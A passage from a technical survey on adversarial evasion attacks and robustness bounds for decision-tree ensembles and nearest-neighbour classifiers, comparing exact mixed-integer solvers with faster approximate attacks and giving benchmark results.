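- **Misclassification:** (a⁺ − a⁻) + (b⁺ − b⁻) + (c⁺ − c⁻) ≥ 0, because the original label is −.

In general, the misclassification constraint sums the leaf variables, each multiplied by its leaf's value. Only the threshold variables have to be declared as integers. The leaf variables can take any value from 0 to 1, because the other constraints force each of them to 0 or 1 once the threshold variables are fixed. The solver therefore has fewer variables to branch on.

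The objective measures how far x′ is from x = (4, 4). The x1 term is 1 if x′ is at or below 3, 0 if it is between 3 and 5, and 1 if it is above 5, which can be written as 1 + p3 − p5. The x2 term is 0 if x′ is at or below 6 and 2 if it is above 6, which is 2 − 2q6.

| Norm | Objective |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | minimise (1 + p3 − p5) + (2 − 2q6) |
| ℓ2, squared | minimise (1 + p3 − p5) + (4 − 4q6) |
| ℓ∞ | minimise t, subject to 1 + p3 − p5 ≤ t and 2 − 2q6 ≤ t |

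The same method works for any number of thresholds. The constant for a feature is the distance to its highest interval, and the weight of each threshold variable is the distance to the interval just below the threshold minus the distance to the one just above. For ℓ2, the distances are squared, but the objective stays linear because they are known numbers and the variables only determine which ones apply.

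This program is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing the leaf variables with threshold variables turns the misclassification constraint into

1 + 2(p3 − p5) − 2q6 ≥ 0

Since p3 − p5 is never positive, q6 must be 0, and then p3 must equal p5. So x2 must rise above 6, and x1 must be at most 3 or above 5. The objectives are 3 for ℓ1, 5 for squared ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, which match the radii found earlier.

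Deeper trees need slightly different constraints. The single tree in an earlier example tested x1 ≤ 5 at the root, then x2 ≤ 9 on the left, leading to leaves A and B. On the right it tested x1 ≤ 8, which led to E if the answer was no. If the answer was yes, it tested x2 ≤ 3, leading to C or D. With the same naming of thresholds, the constraints that link its leaves to its tests are:

- A + B = p5 and C + D + E = 1 − p5
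- A ≤ q9 ≤ 1 − B
- C + D ≤ p8 ≤ 1 − E
- C ≤ q3 ≤ 1 − D

Only the root has equality constraints. If x′ goes left at the root, C, D and E are all 0, but p8 must be 1 because a value that is at most 5 is also at most 8. The equality C + D = p8 would therefore wrongly rule out every x′ that goes left.

### How the solver searches

A solver usually begins by letting the threshold variables take fractional values, which makes the problem an easy linear program. In the running example with ℓ∞, it can set q6 to ½ and make p3 and p5 equal. This satisfies every constraint and gives t = 1, so the radius is at least 1. The solver then tries both whole values of q6. Setting it to 1 makes the misclassification constraint impossible to satisfy, and setting it to 0 gives t = 2, which a real input can achieve. The search ends here after one branching, but a large ensemble may require a huge number of them.

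How the constraints are written also affects the search. The total of three votes is always odd, so the misclassification constraint could require a total of at least 1 instead of at least 0 without excluding any valid solution. That version rules out q6 = ½, and the first linear program then gives 2. Kantchelian and colleagues also chose an encoding that avoids constraints with large artificial constants, and report that it is tight and that its running times are acceptable for common models.

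Zhang and colleagues later timed this program on much larger datasets, with the commercial solver Gurobi and 20 processor threads. The table gives the average time to find one exact ℓ∞ radius. For datasets with more than two classes, the number of trees includes only those for the two classes involved in the attack.

| Dataset | Features | Boosted trees | Time, boosted trees | Time, random forest |
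|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.084 s | 0.054 s |
| IJCNN | 22 | 60 | 6.6 s | 0.34 s |
| Webspam | 254 | 100 | 27.5 s | 2.6 s |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 28.7 s | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 400 | 375 s | 21.4 s |
| Covtype | 54 | 160 | 10 min | 72.2 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 15 min | 34.1 s |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 52 min | 20.9 s |

At 52 minutes each, attacking 100 HIGGS inputs would take more than three and a half days. Neither the number of features nor the number of trees predicts the time well. HIGGS took the longest although it has only 28 features. Attacking the 1,000 trees of depth 4 for the digits 2 and 6 took much less time than attacking 400 trees of depth 8 on the full MNIST data.

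The solving time also depends on the norm. On the boosted MNIST model, it averaged 57 seconds for ℓ1, 33 seconds for ℓ2 and 375 seconds for ℓ∞. Models trained to resist attacks often took longer, with an average of 74 minutes for ℓ∞ on Fashion-MNIST. For an ensemble that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine.

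*Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) reports that its experiments did not support optimistic claims about solver-based methods on large datasets and forests. More specialised exact methods, such as the precomputed maps of Khouna and colleagues, can do better.

### A comparison of models from 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare tree ensembles with other classifiers. The models were trained on 11,876 images to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 test images that every model classified correctly, they found the smallest change that altered each model's prediction, measuring its size by ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of pixels changed.

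| Model | Test error | How they found the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 1.5% each | exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | exact |
| Combination of linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | approximate |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | approximate |

The boosted trees and the random forest were the most brittle models by all four measures, although they were about as accurate as the best of the others. Tiny ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes could alter their predictions. The support vector machine appeared hardest to attack.

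The last column of the table shows why the comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is less reliable. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two only with methods that give no guarantee, mainly gradient descent, so their true radii may be smaller than the measured ones, whereas the radii for the tree ensembles were exact. The comparison with the linear models and their combination is more reliable because the method was exact on both sides. Even so, it covers one pair of digits and one trained model of each kind, and Kantchelian and colleagues tuned the models directly on the test images.

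### Attacking the same ensemble many times

Measuring the robustness of a classifier takes hundreds or thousands of attacks on the same model, and the usual methods start from scratch each time. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples for one ensemble tend to change the same few features. When they generated 10,000 examples each for MNIST and Webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

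One method lets only the frequently changed features move and fixes the others at their original values. Tests on fixed features have known results, so the method removes those tests and every branch that the input can no longer reach. The mixed-integer program for this pruned ensemble has fewer variables. Any adversarial example it finds also works on the full ensemble, because neither the original input nor the adversarial example reaches the removed branches.

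But the pruned search can miss adversarial examples. If only x2 may change in the three-tree forest, x1 stays at 4 and T1 and T2 always vote −. The pruned search then finds nothing, even though the full forest has an adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 2. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also tested a mixed search, which runs the full attack whenever the pruned one finds nothing or runs out of time.

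To choose the features, they attack a few batches of 100 inputs and rank the features by how often the attacks change them. They start with the top 5% and expand the set, up to 40%, until a statistical test indicates with 90% confidence that the pruned search misses fewer than 25% of the adversarial examples that the full search would find. In the experiments, the pruned search missed 7.5% on average and 17.1% at most. The selected set contained 17% of the features on average.

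They tested the method on ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, using both the mixed-integer program and Veritas, the search ordered by the ensemble's output. The pruned search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and up to 36 times. The mixed search was on average 4 times as fast as the full search, and up to 21 times. The table gives some results for the mixed-integer program on ordinary ensembles, though the largest gains came in other settings. The times are for 10,000 attacks, with each full search limited to one minute.

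| Dataset and model | Full search | Speedup, pruned | Speedup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, boosted trees | 23.9 min | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, random forest | 36.6 min | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Covtype, boosted trees | 9.9 min | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Covtype, random forest | 25.7 min | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| HIGGS, boosted trees | 3.3 h | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| HIGGS, random forest | 5.1 h | 3.0 | 1.4 |

In the experiments of Cascioli and colleagues, the full search took about 0.14 seconds per input on the boosted MNIST model, compared with 375 seconds in those of Zhang and colleagues. Cascioli and colleagues used much smaller boosted models, with 50 trees of depth 6 and two classes. They also found random forests harder to attack than boosted trees, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Tree depth may explain the difference. The forests of Cascioli and colleagues had trees of depth 10, which can have 1,024 leaves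 each, while a boosted tree of depth 6 can have only 64. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared forests and boosted ensembles of the same depth. Cascioli and colleagues had to limit their forests to 25 trees for the mixed-integer program because larger ones took too long.

The gains depend on having many features to fix. Cascioli and colleagues saw no consistent improvement on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

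The mixed search also keeps only part of the program's exactness. When paired with an exact attack and given enough time, it correctly determines whether an adversarial example exists within a chosen distance, so it can measure accuracy under attack. But it stops if the pruned search finds an example, even though changing one of the fixed features might have produced a closer one. Cascioli and colleagues confirm that this overestimates the average radius. An attacker who needs the exact radius still has to solve the full program for every input.

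## Fast attacks on forests that give up the guarantee

The exact attack on boosted trees for the HIGGS data took 52 minutes per input, so an attacker with a large ensemble or many inputs usually accepts an adversarial example that is close but may not be the closest. Two fast attacks work directly on the cells. The approximate region-based attack of Yang and colleagues examines only cells that contain training points. The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues starts in an adversarial cell and moves to closer ones by changing one leaf at a time.

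### Searching only the cells that hold training points

The approximate region-based attack has three steps:

1. Find the s′ training points closest to x among those whose training label differs from f(x).
2. Find the cell that contains each of these points.
3. Measure the distance from x to each cell, and return the closest point of the nearest one.

Yang and colleagues set s′ to 50 for 3-NN and 100 for forests. The running time is s′ times the time needed for one cell, however many cells the classifier has.

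In a forest, the second step runs the forest once on the training point to get its leaf tuple. This tuple is always valid, so the attack never checks an empty one. It then computes the distance from the list of gaps. For 3-NN, the cell belongs to the training point and its two nearest stored neighbours, and measuring the distance requires solving a linear program.

For 1-NN, the restriction barely weakens the attack. Every cell contains its own stored point, so the attack can miss the nearest adversarial cell only by stopping too early. On the nine datasets of Yang and colleagues, its mean ℓ∞ change equalled the exact attack's on five and was at most about 4% larger on the other four. With more neighbours or more trees, most cells contain no training point, and the nearest adversarial cell may be one of them.

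### Training points that the classifier gets wrong

Yang and colleagues claim that the approximate attack always returns a valid adversarial example. They argue that each cell it searches contains a training example whose label differs from f(x), so the classifier must give the whole cell a label other than f(x). The argument depends on the classifier labelling those training points correctly, but a forest may misclassify some of them.

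In the running example, T1 votes + if x1 > 5, T2 votes + if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes + if x2 > 6. Suppose the training set has a point at (7, 5) with the label +. Only T1 votes + there, so the forest labels the point −, the same label it gives the input (4, 4). The point's cell is 1 away from the input, and the attack would return (5.1, 4), which is not an adversarial example. The true ℓ∞ radius is 2. One misclassified point like this is enough to make the result wrong, because the attack keeps the smallest distance it finds, and a cell where the forest keeps the input's label is often closer than any adversarial one.

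The claim holds for 1-NN, apart from ties, because each stored point is its own nearest neighbour. It can fail for 3-NN if the two other stored points nearest a + point are both −.

Such mistakes are probably common in practice. Yang and colleagues' forests correctly labelled 75% of test inputs on Covtype and 79% on Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 6. Accuracy is usually higher on the training points, but trees with at most five levels of tests can rarely separate all of them.

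The remedy is to choose training points by the classifier's predictions instead of their training labels. This would also add some useful cells, because a − point that the forest labels + lies in an adversarial cell, and the published algorithm skips it. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* (2020), a blog post about the same attack, describes a slightly different version that starts from the cells the classifier labels differently from the input and keeps those with training points, nearest points first. That version returns only valid adversarial examples.

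### A clear win on 3-NN and a near draw on forests

The table gives the mean ℓ∞ change over 100 test inputs. For 3-NN, the "best rival" is whichever of three other attacks needed the smallest change on that dataset: a straight-line attack, a gradient attack on a smooth imitation of the classifier, or a decision-based black-box attack. For forests, the only rival was the black-box attack.

| Dataset | 3-NN: best rival | 3-NN: region-based | Forest: black-box | Forest: region-based |
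|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | .391 | .278 | .364 | .446 |
| Cancer | .329 | .204 | .451 | .383 |
| Covtype | .200 | .108 | .233 | .214 |
| Diabetes | .130 | .078 | .181 | .184 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | .129 | .051 | .206 | .188 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | .234 | .094 | .188 | .246 |
| Fourclass | .101 | .096 | .159 | .133 |
| Halfmoon | .105 | .096 | .182 | .149 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | .221 | .097 | .250 | .250 |

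On 3-NN, the region-based attack found smaller changes than its rivals on all nine datasets, and on the three image datasets its changes were less than half as large as the best rival's. On forests, it found smaller changes on five datasets and larger ones on three, and it tied on MNIST at the printed precision. Yang and colleagues count this as five wins and four losses. Its changes on forests were at best 18% smaller than the black-box attack's, and on Fashion-MNIST 3 and 5 they were 31% larger.

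That result is weak for an attack that knows every threshold and has the training data, since the attack it was compared with sees only labels. The comparison also doesn't show how far either attack was from the true radius, because Yang and colleagues considered exact attacks on their forests infeasible.

### Why training points are a poor guide to a forest's cells

Zhang and colleagues compared the approximate region-based attack on boosted trees with the exact optimum from the mixed-integer program. On Diabetes, the attack's mean ℓ∞ change was .113 and the optimum was .056. On MNIST, they were .983 and .014. The features run from 0 to 1, so .983 is close to the largest change possible.

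A likely cause is that the cells of a large ensemble are much smaller than the gaps between training points. Neither paper tests this explanation, but the running example shows how it could happen.

Suppose a + training point lies at (9, 9). Its cell consists of all inputs with x1 above 5 and x2 above 6. This cell is 2 away from (4, 4) in ℓ∞, so the attack finds the true radius. Now let T1 split its right branch again at x1 = 8 and T3 split its right branch again at x2 = 8, with the new leaves still voting +. No prediction changes, but the cell of (9, 9) shrinks to the inputs with both features above 8, which is 4 away. The nearest adversarial cell, with x1 between 5 and 8 and x2 between 6 and 8, is still 2 away, but the attack never examines it because it holds no training point.

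With more thresholds, the cell shrinks further towards the training point, and the attack does little more than move x onto a training example of another class. Two images of different digits nearly always have some pixel that is dark in one and bright in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is close to 1, which would explain the figure of .983.

The other datasets fit this account. The attack's changes were 1.1 times the optimum with 4 trees (a breast cancer dataset), twice the optimum with 20 trees (Diabetes), and 25 times the optimum with 300 trees (HIGGS). The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the number of features, so the pattern is only suggestive.

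Searching more training points would probably not have helped, because Zhang and colleagues' version of the attack seems to have already searched the cells of all the training points of other classes, not just the nearest 100. The evidence is its running time, which rose from less than a millisecond per input on the breast cancer data, with a few hundred training examples, to 55 seconds on HIGGS, with 10.5 million.

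A cruder method does better on the modified forest. The attacker moves (9, 9) straight towards (4, 4) for as long as the label stays +, and stops just above (6, 6), which is 2 away from (4, 4) in ℓ∞. Straight-line attacks did badly on 1-NN, where each cell extends about halfway to the neighbouring stored points. In a forest, the + region around a training point may consist of thousands of cells, and the straight line can cross all of them.

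### The same shortcut for counterfactual explanations

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use the same restriction in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*. They search only the box-shaped regions of the forest that contain data points, which turns the problem into a kind of nearest-neighbour search over at most as many boxes as there are points. The search time no longer depends on the number of leaf tuples, so the method is fast enough for interactive use with large forests.

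They also regard the restriction as an advantage, since it steers the answer towards regions of the input space where real examples occur. Someone who wants to know how to qualify for a loan has little use for a combination of age, income and debt that no applicant has ever had. But an attacker who wants to measure the robustness radius also needs to consider inputs that resemble no real example, because the definition counts every input.

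Even for explanations, giving up the guarantee can do harm. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* warns that heuristic methods may recommend far larger changes than necessary and that their errors can affect people unevenly, giving one applicant useful advice and another a needlessly difficult target. The modified forest has this problem too. An applicant whose nearest favourable cell contains a past case gets the smallest change, while one whose nearest favourable cell is empty may get a change twice as large.

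### Changing one leaf at a time

The leaf-tuple attack uses the thresholds and leaf values of the trees but no training data. It always holds an adversarial leaf tuple, together with the point in that tuple's box closest to x, and tries to bring the point closer:

1. **Start.** Draw random points around x from a normal distribution until one has a different label. Then use a binary search on the line between that point and x to find an adversarial point closer to x.
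2. **Find the binding trees.** These are the trees whose current leaf has an edge that passes through the current point.
3. **List the neighbours.** For each binding tree, keep the leaves of all the other trees and find every other leaf of this tree that overlaps them. Each one gives a valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single leaf.
4. **Move.** Among the neighbours with an adversarial label, choose the one closest to x. If it is closer than the current tuple, move there and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

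Zhang and colleagues prove that only the binding trees matter. The current point is as close to x as its box allows, so if a feature still differs from that of x, the edge of some tree's leaf stops it from moving closer. If a tree's leaf has no such edge, switching to another leaf of that tree doesn't remove the obstacle. In a model for MNIST with 400 relevant trees, about 125 were binding at a typical step.

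The pairwise property of boxes ensures that every tuple in step 3 is valid. The attack computes a neighbour's label by subtracting the old leaf's value from the ensemble's total and adding the new one, so it doesn't need to run the whole ensemble again. On MNIST, the attack examined an average of 368 neighbours per step and took about 159 steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one step takes about as much computation as running the whole ensemble once, while decision-based attacks usually run it hundreds of times per step.

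The modified forest shows how the attack improves on a poor start. The table skips the binary search and starts in the cell containing (9, 9). It lists the neighbours that are closer to x = (4, 4) than the current cell is.

| Move | Tree that changes | x1 | x2 | Forest | ℓ2 distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | above 8 | above 8 | + | 5.66 | |
| 1 | T1 | (5, 8] | above 8 | + | 4.12 | chosen |
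| 1 | T1 | (3, 5] | above 8 | − | 4 | harmless |
| 1 | T3 | above 8 | (6, 8] | + | 4.47 | further than 4.12 |
| 1 | T3 | above 8 | up to 6 | − | 4 | harmless |
| 2 | T3 | (5, 8] | (6, 8] | + | 2.24 | chosen |
| 2 | T3 | (5, 8] | up to 6 | − | 1 | harmless |
| 2 | T1 | (3, 5] | above 8 | − | 4 | harmless |
| 3 | T1 | (3, 5] | (6, 8] | − | 2 | harmless |
| 3 | T3 | (5, 8] | up to 6 | − | 1 | harmless |

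At the third move, no adversarial neighbour is closer, so the attack stops at √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the true ℓ2 radius.

In ℓ∞, the same search would stop too soon. The first move brings x1 closer but leaves x2 at 8, so the ℓ∞ distance stays at 4 and the move does not count as an improvement under the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the ℓ2 distance to break ties in ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The second move then lowers the ℓ∞ distance to 2.

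### How good a neighbourhood is

The size of each step is a compromise between speed and reach, and Zhang and colleagues tested both a smaller and a larger neighbourhood than their own. The smaller one moves one feature across the edge of the current box, which gives at most 2d choices. This is quick, but it may never reach a leaf that depends on several features at once. The larger one moves the point to any other leaf of any tree, and the leaves it falls into in the remaining trees change accordingly. This reaches more cells, but the attack has to run the ensemble again for each candidate.

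| Boosted trees, mean ℓ2 change | One feature | One leaf | Any leaf, others follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .229 (0.07 s) | .108 (0.11 s) | .081 (2.37 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST | .181 (0.06 s) | .096 (0.22 s) | .080 (3.93 s) |
| HIGGS | .011 (0.02 s) | .009 (0.03 s) | .008 (3.17 s) |

Changing one leaf gave most of the benefit of the larger neighbourhood in a small fraction of the time. On MNIST, the changes it made to the input were less than half as large as those of the one-feature search, but a third larger than those of the slowest version. For this test, Zhang and colleagues turned off a step that their full attack uses to escape from dead ends. That step shifts each feature slightly with a probability of 0.1 and continues from the new point if it is adversarial and closer to the original input. It stops after 300 failed trials.

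### What the stopping point guarantees

When the attack stops, no single leaf change gives an adversarial tuple closer to x. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result about the leaves of all tuples that are one leaf change from the final tuple and closer to x, whatever their label. No valid adversarial tuple made from these leaves is closer to x than the final tuple, even if it differs from the final tuple in many trees.

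The proof uses the fact that the ensemble adds up its trees' values. Suppose such a closer adversarial tuple existed. Each of its new leaves moves the total towards the label of x, away from it, or not at all. If one of them doesn't move the total towards that label, making that change alone keeps the tuple adversarial. If they all do, their combined effect still isn't enough to restore the label, so one of them alone isn't enough either. In both cases, a single change would have given a closer adversarial tuple, and the attack would not have stopped.

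The guarantee does not cover leaves that become possible only when two trees change together. In the original forest of three trees, take x = (3.5, 4), which has the label −. Of the two adversarial cells, the right one (x1 above 5, x2 above 6) is 2.5 away in ℓ2, and the left one (x1 at most 3, x2 above 6) is 2.06 away. Moving from the right cell to the left one requires changing T1 and T2 together. Changing T1 alone or T3 alone gives a harmless cell, and changing T2 alone gives an empty tuple, because x1 cannot be both above 5 and at most 3. The attack therefore stops at the right cell, which is 21% farther away than the left one.

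Zhang and colleagues deal with such dead ends by running the attack from 20 random starts and keeping the best result. In this small forest, one start on the left side is enough. For larger ensembles, they estimated how many leaves would have to change at once to get from the attack's answer to the optimum while coming closer at every step. The median was about seven on MNIST and eight on HIGGS. Checking all combinations of eight leaves would be far too slow, so using more starts is more practical.

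### Results on boosted trees and random forests

Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with SignOPT, HopSkipJump, Cube and the approximate region-based attack. SignOPT and HopSkipJump are decision-based. SignOPT looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest to x, while HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces at the current point and moves in that direction. Cube, which Andriushchenko and Hein designed for tree ensembles, needs the ensemble's scores but not its structure. It moves a few random features to the edge of the allowed ℓ∞ range and keeps the change if the ensemble's margin for the original label falls.

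The table gives the mean ℓ∞ change on boosted trees.

| Dataset | Optimum | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT | Region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .222 | .235 | .530 | .256 | .258 | .247 |
| Diabetes | .056 | .059 | .080 | .078 | .083 | .113 |
| IJCNN | .031 | .033 | .035 | .043 | .043 | .074 |
| Covtype | .028 | .032 | .036 | .074 | .047 | .086 |
| HIGGS | .004 | .004 | .005 | .012 | .009 | .099 |
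| Webspam | .0008 | .001 | .003 | .023 | .013 | .051 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | .065 | .097 | .143 | .277 | .480 | .963 |
| MNIST | .014 | .029 | .056 | .117 | .195 | .983 |
| Fashion-MNIST | .013 | .028 | .038 | .065 | .155 | .607 |

The leaf-tuple attack came closest to the optimum on every dataset. Its changes were between 1.00 and 2.15 times the smallest possible, with the largest ratios on the images. Cube was second on all except two datasets, but its changes on the breast cancer data were more than twice the optimum. The region-based attack came last everywhere except on breast cancer, where it was second. Most of these figures are averages over 500 inputs, but on the four slowest datasets the optimum is averaged over only 50, so the ratios there are less certain.

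The leaf-tuple attack was also the fastest on most of the datasets. On MNIST it took 0.24 seconds per input, compared with 3.7 for SignOPT, 4.4 for Cube and 375 for the exact program. On HIGGS it took 0.036 seconds instead of 52 minutes.

Random forests gave even better results. The next table shows the mean change over 100 inputs in both norms.

| Dataset | ℓ2: optimum | ℓ2: leaf-tuple | ℓ2: Cube | ℓ∞: optimum | ℓ∞: leaf-tuple | ℓ∞: Cube |
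|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .402 | .413 | 1.03 | .332 | .340 | .797 |
| Diabetes | .146 | .151 | .260 | .103 | .111 | .159 |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | .194 | .207 | .439 | .121 | .130 | .135 |
| MNIST | .018 | .018 | .057 | .009 | .010 | .017 |
| Fashion-MNIST | .066 | .066 | .141 | .032 | .036 | .036 |
| Covtype | .055 | .055 | .087 | .048 | .048 | .050 |
| HIGGS | .009 | .009 | .015 | .006 | .007 | .008 |

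In ℓ2, the leaf-tuple attack matched the optimum at the printed precision on four of these datasets and was at most 7% above it on the rest. It also matched the optimum on the two datasets missing from the table, IJCNN and Webspam. In ℓ∞, the ratios range from 1.00 to 1.17, though the highest is .007 to .006, and rounding alone could account for much of that gap.

Cube looks much worse in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞ because it searches for small ℓ∞ changes, and Zhang and colleagues measured the ℓ2 size of what it found. In the ℓ∞ columns, which are the fair comparison, Cube tied with the leaf-tuple attack on Fashion-MNIST and came close on several other datasets, but it took about 30 times as long on Fashion-MNIST and 35 times as long on HIGGS.

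Zhang and colleagues did not run the region-based attack on random forests, so its distance from the optimum on them is unknown, and the large gaps above apply only to boosted trees. The test settings also differed, since Yang and colleagues used shallow trees and reduced images, while Zhang and colleagues attacked large ensembles on full images. Small ensembles with few features have larger cells, which may explain why the attack did better for Yang and colleagues and failed for Zhang and colleagues.

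### The choice of starting points

The leaf-tuple attack chooses its starting points at random, and some are much better than others. In *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, Pigmans (2024) ran the attack on the same nine boosted models with different numbers of starting points, using 100 test inputs per dataset and repeating each run 50 times. Adding starting points kept lowering the average distance on every dataset except breast cancer, where the attack had already reached the optimum.

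Pigmans then used 1,000 starts for each input. For most inputs in the breast cancer data, every start led to the optimum, and no input needed more than 50 starts on average. For most of the MNIST digits, no start led to the optimum. Different starts for the same digit gave ℓ∞ distances that differed by up to 0.8. A fixed number of starts therefore wastes time on easy inputs and is too small for hard ones. If an attacker could tell in advance which inputs were hard, the same computing time would give better results.

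Pigmans looked for a better way to choose the starts:

- **Other random distributions.** Starts drawn closer to x or further away improved some subsets of the data by 5–7%, but the gains did not carry over to the remaining inputs.
- **A fixed direction.** Always starting from the same direction sometimes beat random starts on the simpler datasets and did much worse on the larger ones.
- **All the main directions.** This did much worse than random starts, even with 5 to 20 times as many starts.
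- **Starts that worked before.** Reusing good starts from earlier inputs matched or slightly beat random ones, provided that the attack had enough of them to choose from.

The last result resembles the finding of Cascioli and colleagues that attacks on one ensemble tend to change the same features, but the gain here was much smaller. An attacker with the training data could also start from nearby training points of other classes. This might work because, in the modified forest, (9, 9) gave a poor answer when the attack measured only its cell but led to the optimum after two leaf changes. The size of the training points' cells would then matter less.

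### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers test black-box attacks on forests and boosted trees in security applications, and show that the results depend strongly on how the attack moves through the input space.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) compared attacks on XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score, worked well. ZOO, which estimates a slope from small changes to the input, hardly worked at all, as expected for a step function. One model scored 0.977 for robustness against ZOO. Training it on examples from Square Attack made it more resistant to Square Attack but lowered its score against ZOO to 0.928. The first score mostly reflected ZOO's failure to find a direction, so it is weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

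A random search can also fail on trees. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) attacked detectors of malicious network traffic with SimBA, which changes one feature at a time and tries only the two ends of that feature's allowed range. With a budget of 0.5, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attacks and XGBoost 99.3%. Such a search can skip over a cell where the label changes. If a forest's label changes only for x1 between 5 and 8, an attack that starts at 4 and tries only −1 and 9 will miss it.

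The weak attack's failure could not show whether the forests were robust or the attack was poor, so the paper checked the result with the exact mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. Under the same limits as the attack, the program could alter only features that an attacker controls and had to keep them consistent with one another. It confirmed that the ensembles were robust, as the weak attack had suggested, but only within these limits. The paper notes that the result was unexpected, since dedicated attacks can evade tree ensembles.

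*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a decision-based attack for tabular data and applies it to a random forest, among other models. The attack starts with the feature that has the largest SHAP value, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and then searches along the boundary without a gradient. Choosing a feature this way is a weakness when the goal is to find small changes, because a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction while its thresholds are far from x.

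Exact solvers have also improved, which reduces the need for approximate attacks on medium-sized ensembles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, compares three kinds of solver for finding the nearest counterfactual:

- **Constraint programming**, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of a solution, appears to be the most versatile.
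- **MaxSAT**, which looks for the true-or-false assignment that satisfies the most valuable set of logical conditions, does best on forests whose trees cast whole votes.
- **Mixed-integer programming** remains competitive when the same ensemble handles many inputs and has a moderate number of thresholds.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* extends the MaxSAT method to forests that average probabilities. It tests all three kinds of solver on ten datasets and measures how good their answers are when they stop early. An exact solver that runs out of time can still return the best adversarial example it has found, so it can also serve as an approximate attack. An attacker could start the solver from the leaf-tuple attack's answer and use the remaining time to search for a closer example.

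## Proving that no closer adversarial example exists

The fast attacks give only upper bounds on the robustness radius. The best possible lower bound is the radius itself, but it is hard to compute for a large forest. Practical certifiers therefore use a larger set that contains every adversarial input and whose distance from x is easier to compute. No adversarial input can be closer to x than this set, so the set's distance from x is a lower bound on the radius.

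### A lower bound for one neighbour

The exact attack on 1-NN by Wang and colleagues solves quadratic programs for stored points whose labels differ from x's. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, also derives a lower bound that doesn't require solving any of these programs.

Take one such stored point s. The altered input x + δ must be at least as close to s as to every stored point t with the label of x. In terms of δ, this constraint is

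⟨s − t, δ⟩ ≥ c(t), where c(t) = ½(‖x − s‖² − ‖x − t‖²)

Choose a weight λ(t) ≥ 0 for each t, and let v be the sum of the vectors λ(t)(s − t). Since ‖δ − v‖² cannot be negative,

½‖δ‖² ≥ ⟨v, δ⟩ − ½‖v‖² ≥ Σ λ(t)c(t) − ½‖v‖²

The second step uses the constraints. The expression on the right does not contain δ, so any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the change needed to reach the region of s. The dual program finds the weights that make this expression largest, and its solution gives the exact distance.

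The quickest choice is to give a positive weight to a single t. If c(t) is positive, the best weight is c(t)/‖s − t‖², and the bound becomes

‖δ‖ ≥ (‖x − s‖² − ‖x − t‖²) / (2‖s − t‖)

This is the distance from x to the halfway boundary between s and t, which the exact attack also uses for screening. The input has to cross the boundary for every t, so the farthest one gives the best bound for s. An attacker is free to choose any s, so the lower bound on the radius is the smallest of these values:

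ρ(f, x) ≥ min over s of ( max over t of (‖x − s‖² − ‖x − t‖²) / (2‖s − t‖) )

Negative values count as zero.

In the earlier example, a 1-NN rule stores (4, 0) and (−2, 2) with the label − and (4, 2) with the label +, and the input is (0, 0). The two boundaries around the + cell are the lines x2 = 1 and x1 = 1. Each is 1 away from the input, so the bound is 1, but the true ℓ2 radius is √2 ≈ 1.41 because the input must cross both. Giving positive weights to both − points raises the bound to the true radius. With weights of ½ for (4, 0) and 1/6 for (−2, 2), v is (1, 1) and the right-hand side is 2 − 1 = 1, so ‖δ‖ is at least √2.

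The single-weight bound can be much too small when the closest adversarial point lies on many boundaries. If 50 boundaries met at right angles and were equally far from x, the true distance would be about seven times the bound. The closest adversarial point for an MNIST digit typically lies on dozens of boundaries, yet the bound averaged 1.370 over 100 digits, close to the exact average of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, the bound averaged 1.073 and the exact value 1.128. A single boundary evidently accounts for most of the distance in these datasets.

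The bound saves little time when k is 1. Computing it took 102 seconds for the 100 MNIST digits, compared with 178 seconds for the exact attack. The bound is more useful for larger k, where the exact attack is much harder.

### More neighbours

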